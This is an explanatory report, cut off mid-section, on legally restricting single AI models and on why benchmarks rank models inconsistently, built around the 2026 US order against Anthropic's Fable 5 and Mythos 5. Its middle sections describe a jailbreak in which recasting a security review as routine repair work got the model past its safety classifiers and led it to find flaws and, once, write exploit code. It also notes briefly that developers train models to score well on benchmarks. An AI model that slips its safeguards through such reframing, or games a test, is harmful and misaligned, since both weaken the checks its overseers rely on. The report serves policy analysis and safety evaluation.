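# Restricting a single AI model by law when benchmarks disagree about how capable it is

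## What does it mean to restrict one model by law, and why does its ranking matter?

An AI model is the trained program underneath a chatbot or a coding assistant. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable ones. Governments have mostly regulated these models by category, so that every model above a certain size carries the same duties, but in June 2026 the US government restricted two models by name. A model-specific restriction is a legal limit on the release, sale or use of one named AI model. Unlike a rule for a whole category, it raises the question of why that model was restricted and similar ones were not. Test results are the obvious evidence, but they often disagree about which model is the most capable.

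### Class rules, designations and emergency orders

A class rule applies to every model that fits a general description. California's law on advanced AI, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives in full, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. To apply the definition, the state needs to know how much computing power a company used, but doesn't need to compare models with one another. Computing power is a crude measure of ability, so *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a compute threshold should serve only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

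A designation is an official decision that a named model or company falls into a regulated category. The EU's AI Act combines designation with a class rule. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's online edition, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that a particular model has equivalent capabilities or impact. In both cases, the model is classified as having "systemic risk", and its provider takes on the same extra duties.

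Some designations do not restrict a model by themselves. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told US agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

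An emergency order restricts one model immediately, often before anyone outside government has seen the evidence. In the example that prompted much of the current debate, the US Commerce Department sent a letter on 12 June 2026 imposing an export-licence requirement on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The law firm Mayer Brown called the step unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department lifted the requirement on 30 June, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

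A restriction needs more justification the fewer models it covers. Those who write a rule for a class of models have to defend the criteria that define the class. An official who designates a model under that rule has to show that it meets the criteria. An official who issues an emergency order against one model has to explain why it must come off the market immediately while its competitors stay on sale.

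### How testers measure a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. HumanEval, for example, is a set of programming problems, and a model's score is the share it solves. A capability ranking lists models in order of their scores.

A comparator model is the model that testers measure another model against. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study published by the Commission's research centre, combines several benchmarks into a single score and uses the comparator's score as the threshold. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration, but leaves the actual choice of comparator to the enforcement authority, to make on legal, policy and risk grounds.

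Elicitation means the prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training that testers use to get a model's best performance. The same help improves some models more than others. When Anthropic had its Claude Fable 5 model play the card game Slay the Spire, access to files for keeping notes improved its play three times as much as it improved the play of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who withheld the files would have measured a different gap between the two. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, warns that an evaluation without effective elicitation can badly misjudge what a model can do.

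A capability threshold is a level of ability at which extra safeguards or legal duties apply. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was at that level.

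Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use of a model. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block.

### Absolute, relative and marginal claims

A regulator who calls a model too dangerous to leave on the market could be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse. The absolute claim is that the model can do something dangerous. The relative claim is that it does this better than other models. The marginal claim is that restricting it would lower the total risk.

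Suppose a regulator tests four models on 100 programs, each with one serious hidden flaw. Model A, which the regulator is considering restricting, finds 62 of the flaws. Models B, C and D find 64, 61 and 59. All four are on sale at similar prices with similar safeguards.

The absolute claim about A is true, since A can find serious flaws. The relative claim is false because B scored higher. With only 100 programs, the standard error on a score of 62 is about five points, so another set of programs could well rank the four models differently. The marginal claim is also false, or close to it, because an attacker who loses access to A can switch to B the same day.

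A little arithmetic makes the last point more exact. Let *H* be the harm that attackers do with A, *s* the share of that harm from attackers who would switch to a rival, and *q* how well the rival serves them compared with A. Let *D* be the harm that defenders would have prevented with A and can no longer prevent. Then

reduction in risk = *H* × (1 − *s* × *q*) − *D*

If 95% of attackers switch to a rival model that is just as useful, the restriction removes 5% of the harm. It makes things worse if defenders lose more than that while they change tools. If the best rival were only 30% as useful and the same share of attackers switched, the restriction would remove a little over 70% of the harm, before counting the defenders' loss.

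In this sum, A's ranking against its rivals affects both *q* and *D*, the latter because defenders switch tools as well. For *q*, the relevant measure is performance at the dangerous task. A model's place in a general league table, which mixes mathematics, coding and general knowledge, may be a poor guide to that.

A model's rank can also be a poor guide to how much risk it adds. A model that ranks first by a wide margin might add little risk because the runner-up is already good enough for the attack. If all the models are weak, even the best one may be harmless. But a fourth-ranked model might add a lot of risk if it is the only one of the top four that anyone can download and run without any safeguards.

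Testing the model against a fixed description is enough to check the absolute claim, without ranking it against others. The relative claim is a ranking, so it is only as reliable as the benchmark behind it. Checking the marginal claim requires a comparison on the task at issue, as well as facts that benchmark scores don't include, such as the price of the substitutes, who can get them and how well their makers guard them.

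Existing rules and company policies contain all of these claims. OpenAI's "Critical" level is absolute, so a competitor's scores don't affect whether Astra meets it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise defines its main thresholds as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took steps to prevent it. The EU uses a relative test. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises as the leading models improve, and a model can meet it just by matching them.

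Google's policy and California's law both consider how much risk a model adds to what is already available, but they use different baselines. When Google decides whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, it takes other companies' models into account. If similarly capable models are available with few protections, the risk that its own release adds is probably low. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model", meaning something other than a general-purpose AI model. Under California's law, finding the same information in a textbook or on a website would therefore count in model A's favour, but getting it from models B, C or D would not.

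There is a good argument for California's choice, but it supports a rule for the whole class of models and gives no reason to single out A. If every developer could defend its model by pointing to its rivals, four dangerous models would all stay on the market, even though restricting the whole group would cut the risk substantially. A regulator could reply that one model has to be restricted first, but that is convincing only if the regulator also has a plan for the other three.

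Marginal claims bear most directly on whether a restriction will do any good, but testers have studied them least, and the evidence for them is thin. Much of the thinking comes from the debate over open models, which anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) set out a framework for judging how much risk such models add to what already exists, and concluded that earlier studies with incomplete assessments were not enough on their own to show an increase. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and competitors. It added that a comparison on release day is not enough for open models, because users can later retrain them in ways that weaken their protections.

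### The bare model and the deployed product

This assumes that everyone agrees on what they are testing. A tester can examine the model alone or the product that customers use, and the results may differ widely. The AI Act defines the two separately, describing a general-purpose AI system as one based on a general-purpose AI model.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are the same underlying model. The company offered Fable 5 to the general public with full safeguards and gave Mythos 5, with some of them lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. At launch, Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. It also reported that Fable 5's classifiers kept it from making any progress on the company's tests of offensive hacking. The same model could therefore rank first or last, depending on which safeguards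 were on. The Fable 5 result is limited, however, because the testers did not try to get round the safeguards and set the product to block requests outright, whereas a real customer would have received an answer from Opus 4.8.

A restriction may be based on what the model can do with its safeguards or without them. A regulator who worries that someone will steal the model, or that no safeguard will hold for long, needs tests with the safeguards off. One who worries about what the public can do with the product today needs to know how hard it is to jailbreak and how much an attacker gains by doing so. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to record whether safeguards were on or off, justify the choice, and document any attempt to bypass them.

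The comparator also has to match. Suppose instead that A, in the invented case, has much stronger safeguards than its rivals and finds only 2 of the 100 flaws with them on. Someone then discovers a jailbreak that raises the figure to 30, while B, C and D still find about 60 each for anyone who asks. Even with the jailbreak, A remains the least useful of the four to an attacker. A broader jailbreak that restored all 62 would put A back level with the others. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) makes a similar argument against the June order, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a comparator.

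### How strong the evidence has to be

An evidentiary standard is the rule for how strong the proof must be before an official may act or a court will uphold the action. A criminal court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, an ordinary civil court asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, and US courts reviewing government agencies' actions often accept less. OpenAI held itself to a far lower standard with Astra, acting because it could not rule out the danger.

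That standard is sensible for a company taking precautions with its own product, and one alarming result out of five may be enough to meet it. A regulator who has to show that a model is more likely than not the most dangerous on the market must also explain the other four results.

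## What happened when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

The US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), this was the first time it had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. Officials acted about a day after Amazon's chief executive brought them the complaint that prompted the order, and they have said little publicly about their evidence. Most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its products back on sale, and from an outside reviewer it chose.

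### Release and shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Since April it had shared an earlier Mythos model with selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and patch flaws in their own software before attackers did. About 200 firms had access by June, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Fable 5 made the same class of model available to the public, with safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the new models ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and on tests of coding and cybersecurity.

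Anthropic and the administration give different accounts of what led up to the restrictions. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had told officials about the launch several times and that the government did not object. Anthropic itself claims that the government explicitly approved the launch. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official complained that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

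Trust between officials and Anthropic was already low. A couple of weeks earlier, officials had threatened export controls after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign company they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic withdrew the company's access. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan.

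A finding by Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, prompted the restrictions. Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 after the launch, found a way past some of its safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. That concern supports a rule covering all such models, but the government's order applied only to Anthropic. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios. Amazon has not confirmed the tests. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its views on security risks and that it keeps those discussions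 private.

At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an is-informed letter, which the government uses to tell one company that it needs an export licence for a specified item. Mayer Brown noted that the letter rested on a 2018 export-control statute and a section of the export regulations. It required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any other country or to any foreign national anywhere.

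US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched the models off for everyone. The government seems to have intended this. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Lutnick when he realised the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

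### The government's reasons

Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions in his letter, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The public explanations came later, many from unnamed officials.

White House adviser David Sacks gave the fullest on-the-record account in a post on X, summarised in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government issued the order reluctantly after Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue. Sacks also denied any link to Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, but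 Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to the company raised serious questions about its motives.

The next day, Albergotti (2026), *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a second reason. A person familiar with the matter said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls.

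An administration official also told Axios that competing models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This comparison is the closest the government has come to explaining why it restricted only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration before release.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, testified to a House committee in July. He denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a separate part of the department that tests AI models. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

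His testimony doesn't make clear whether the government ran its own tests before or after the letter. A US official told Axios that it ran them once it became apparent that the issue needed attention, which could mean either. Only about a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the order. Politico reported that officials were unmoved by Amodei's arguments because they felt they already had "proof", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. If that report is right, the proof was Amazon's report.

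### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. According to the US official, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and asked for more.

On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", roughly the danger that the models would reach the wrong hands, and found the safeguards appropriate (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed off the market, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This suggests that the department cared more about who could use the model than about what it could do.

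The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to catch Amazon's technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests, so some people who use Fable 5 to repair software now get answers from a less capable model.

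### What the comparison tests found

Anthropic published its main technical account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 30 June. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same.

Anthropic reported that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also reported that every model it tested could reproduce Fable 5's result in the single exploit demonstration. It listed Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, along with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

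The second result is more striking, since Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap line of models. But Anthropic does not say whether Haiku 4.5 could also find the flaws, and it does not give the prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates, so "could" might mean every time or once in fifty tries. Anthropic's first account was also less complete. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, described a demonstration that identified a few minor, previously known flaws, but did not mention any exploit code.

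The main outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic gave her Amazon's report privately and asked for her opinion. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers had used open-source code with published flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused when they asked for a security review but complied when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then turned the output into test scripts through several manual steps.

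Moussouris concluded that this was normal defensive work, and that Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse at fixing software. She said in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) that the report discussed no new flaws in real code. She attributes more of the work to the researchers than Anthropic does, since Anthropic acknowledges that the model itself produced exploit code in one case.

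About 100 security professionals took the same side in an open letter, writing that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good" (Kahn, 2026, *'Fix this code'*). According to Moussouris, the other signatories had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is informed opinion about what rival models can do but not a second check on this bypass.

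Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to conflict with the US official's statement that CAISI and the NSA rejected the company's first fixes. Both may be true, because safeguards can be stronger than anyone else's and still fall short of what officials want for a particularly capable model. But Anthropic reported the favourable verdict and an unnamed official reported the unfavourable one, so a published CAISI report would be better evidence than either account.

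### A minor bypass of a very capable model

In the post that reported these matching results, Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws "more effectively than any other model" and better than all but the most skilled human experts. This is compatible with the matching results, because models that all pass an easy test can still differ in ability.

There is also evidence from outside the company that the Mythos models are unusually capable. Kahn reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking. According to an official cited in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, Mythos found flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours during a joint exercise with US intelligence agencies. This does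 not mean that it could exploit them in that time.

Anthropic's supporters conclude from the matching results that the order had no basis. They have a good case that Fable 5 added little risk on the tasks in Amazon's report. An attacker who lost access to it could have found the same flaws by switching to GPT-5.5 or downloading Kimi K2.7, so the restriction prevented almost none of that harm and took a tool away from security teams.

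The results are narrower than the order, though. They cover what Amazon's researchers obtained, but not what else the same technique might have unlocked. They also have no bearing on the suspected Chinese access, which may not have involved a jailbreak. The order also covered Mythos 5, and a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards is a weak reason to restrict a model whose approved users already had it with some of those safeguards off. Restricting Mythos 5 needed a different justification, perhaps that it was reaching the wrong customers, and the government has never given one in any detail.

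The bypass on a minor task could also be read as a warning of worse to come. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the strongest hacking model available, and a change of wording had got past them. Anthropic says it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and that Amazon's technique got only into that margin. Before the launch, company, government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

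The rarer minor bypasses are in models with basically sound safeguards, the more the bypass should have worried officials. Suppose an official thought on 9 June that there was a 10% chance that Fable 5 had a serious hole, and a 99% chance that someone would find at least a minor bypass within days if it did. Amazon's report raises the chance of a serious hole only to about 11% if people would find a minor bypass that quickly in 90% of sound models, but to about 27% if they would find one in only 30%.

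When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and many security experts agree. That supports the lower figure. An official might still think an 11% risk is too high when the possible harm is large. But in that case, nearly all the reasons for restricting the model existed before Amazon tested anything, and officials should have raised them before the launch, when they could have asked for a delay instead of a recall.

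A direct test would have settled more than either inference. Someone could have tried Amazon's technique on progressively harder targets, ending with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, and recorded which attempts the safeguards blocked. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it does not describe such a test. The government may have run one, since it says it did its own testing.

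### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because nobody had an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

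A grader scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the results:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
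- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets full marks.

If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however easy and well known it is. Gain is measured against the tools that exist at the time, including other AI models. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

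If Anthropic's comparison results are right, Amazon's finding also scores zero, which means Anthropic helped write a rule under which its own incident hardly counts. The rule is still reasonable, because a bypass that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. But it shifts the argument to which comparators testers choose and how much effort they put into them. And as the leading models catch up with one another, a jailbreak of any of them scores lower, even if together they have become more dangerous. California's law avoids this problem by leaving other AI models out of the baseline.

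A grader can raise the final level above the calculated one but can't lower it. For example, a grader can raise it if a fix is unlikely soon because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model. Moussouris said something similar about Amazon's technique, but as a reason to leave the model alone. The more serious worry about Fable 5 was that a minor bypass would lead to a major one. No criterion covers that risk, so a grader who wanted to account for it would have to raise the level at their own discretion.

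### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still off the market, the government asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. Quartz (2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices made the request and wanted to test the model's security before the public could use it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

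On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said a staggered rollout was not how it preferred to release models. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (8 July 2026), CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the government then agreed to a wide release.

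Two weeks after an official said that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government, the next such model, from OpenAI, did. This makes it harder to argue that the administration was only pursuing Anthropic. The treatment was still unequal, because OpenAI negotiated a delay before its launch under the voluntary approach of Executive Order 14409, whereas Anthropic lost two products that customers were already using. Kessler explicitly connected the two methods in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

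GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, although it could find the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. That makes sense if the government restricted models for having Mythos-level hacking ability overall, but it is hard to explain if the government restricted them for the behaviour in Amazon's report. A "Mythos-like" threshold is only usable, however, if testers can agree on which models have reached it.

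## Why do benchmarks rank the same models differently, and can one index settle it?

In the spring of 2026, people disagreed about whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks and found a clear lead for Mythos. The sceptics had read the scores correctly, but some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the tests were too easy for both models to show a gap.

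Benchmarks also disagree because they test different abilities, scores vary by chance, some models were trained on the test material, some tasks or graders are faulty, and companies choose which results to publish. A regulator needs to know which of these causes applies. A longer test can settle a disagreement caused by chance, but if the test measures the wrong skill, making it longer only measures that skill more precisely.

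### Tests of different abilities

Finding a software flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and an attacker needs both. Anthropic had claimed a leap in each. On exploits, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. But Mythos made large gains on the newer tests, which still had room for higher scores.

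The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear, because no public benchmark was still hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI looked at real software instead. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview came out. However, Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may just have searched harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a code library that other AI tools had already checked. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos improved on them mostly by raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

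This helps to explain the dispute over Fable 5. Amazon's researchers mostly got the model to find flaws, the task on which Epoch AI saw the least advantage over older models, so it is not surprising that GPT-5.5 could find the same ones. Officials who wanted to show that the Mythos family was exceptional would have done better to test it on difficult exploits. The UK government's AI Security Institute also got different results for different kinds of task. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag puzzles, where a model breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden text, and "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps.

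In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence of the ability the test is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting them gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Where the articles defined the ability they were testing, 47.8% of the definitions were contested.

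Cybersecurity benchmarks have the same problem. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight of them, with 48,662 questions in total. In four, more than 95% of the questions tested knowledge, such as facts about known flaws. In a fifth, AthenaBench, more than 95% tested analysis. A model that recalls security facts well could lead on one of the knowledge tests and fall behind on AthenaBench, and neither result would show whether it could break into a network.

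A benchmark sometimes measures a model's caution as well as its skill. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, reported that Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a repair task written in the style of a security tester's report. Its successor, Fable 5.1, fixed everything in the same report. The project said this was because the newer model is less likely to mistake a security task for a security problem.

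Models that score about the same on benchmarks can differ widely on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work and graded them against the standard the organisation expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of Epoch AI's general index, but on these tasks Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that this can happen partly because benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks.

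The 17-point gap comes from a small set of tasks, though. In an earlier round in October, Hong and her colleagues found that the previous versions of the two models tied at 65%. That round used 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, an average gap of 17 points over 11 tasks has a 95% interval of about −3 to +37, so it could be due to chance.

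Two benchmarks can also rank models in the same order but show different gaps between them. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on real freelance projects, where human judges compared the models' work with a professional's. Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, two and a half times GPT-5.5's rate of 6.3%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, tested both on office tasks such as customer service and personnel work, where Fable 5 scored 51%, only slightly ahead of GPT-5.5's 47%. A regulator estimating how much users would lose by switching from Fable 5 to GPT-5.5 would get very different answers from the two tests.

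### Sampling error

Suppose that one model solves 66 of 100 tasks and a rival solves 60. The tasks are a sample of all those the tester could have written, and another sample would have given different scores. If each model had its own random set of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.66 × 0.34 / 100 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.068

or 6.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the difference is 6 points, give or take 13.4, or from about −7 to +19. The result is therefore compatible with the rival being 7 points better. The tester would need about 500 tasks per model for the interval around a 6-point gap to exclude zero, and about 4,500 for a 2-point gap.

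Testers usually give both models the same tasks, which helps because an unusually hard set then lowers both scores. Only the tasks on which the models differ affect the gap. Let *b* be the number that only the leader solves, *c* the number that only the rival solves, and *n* the total. The standard error is then roughly

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

The same 6-point lead can now mean quite different things:

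| Tasks only the leader solves | Tasks only the rival solves | Approximate 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | +1 to +11 |
| 10 | 4 | −1 to +13 |
| 23 | 17 | −6 to +18 |

If the higher-scoring model solves every task the other does and six more, it is probably better. If each model solves many tasks that the other fails, pairing their results by task hardly helps to show which is better, and the models have different strengths that their total scores don't show. A regulator can't tell these cases apart from two percentages, so it should ask for the results on each task.

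A model can also score differently when it repeats the same test, because its answers vary by chance. Ruby on Rails runs each task three times. Fable 5.1 completed about 95% of the tasks in preliminary runs but, in the project's words, "got unlucky in the official run".

Large tests can identify a leader with some confidence even when the order below it is uncertain. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) has 899 questions and warns that gaps of less than about 2 points between models are too small to resolve. Yet the top model kept first place 94% of the time when models were repeatedly ranked on a random half of the questions. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

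### How to put a number on disagreement

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. One common version, Kendall's tau, takes every possible pair of models and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

It is +1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

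The four invented models from the first section ranked B, A, C, D at finding flaws. If a second benchmark ranked them A, C, B, D, the two rankings would disagree about B and A and about B and C, and agree about the other four of the six pairs. Tau would be (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Both benchmarks put D last, but B comes first on one and third on the other.

Real benchmarks can agree even less. Berriche and colleagues compared two pairs of similar tasks from the cybersecurity benchmarks CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, and found tau values of 0.29 and 0.24 for the same ten models. Ten models make 45 pairs, so if there were no ties, 16 pairs of models were ranked in opposite order in the first comparison and 17 in the second.

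Agreement can be much higher when a benchmark closely resembles the work it is meant to predict. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models forecast the effects of changes at a company, compared its ranking of 12 models with a ranking based on real changes. The two rankings agreed on the better forecaster in 89% of pairs, a tau of about 0.78. But one model still fell from second place to fifth, because the models in fourth to eighth place on the real changes had nearly equal scores. Agreement also fell noticeably when the researchers left out two changes at US banks. A rank correlation is an average over the whole list, so even a high one doesn't assure a regulator that the single model being restricted is ranked correctly.

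Rank correlation (tau) can help show whether two benchmarks rank models differently by chance or because they measure different things. *STRABLE* (2026) derived the tau to expect between two independent benchmarks of the same size that draw their tasks from the same pool, and showed that it rises towards 1 as the benchmarks grow. If two benchmarks are large and tau is still low, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the regulator should look at what the tests contain and how the testers grade them.

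### Practice on the test material

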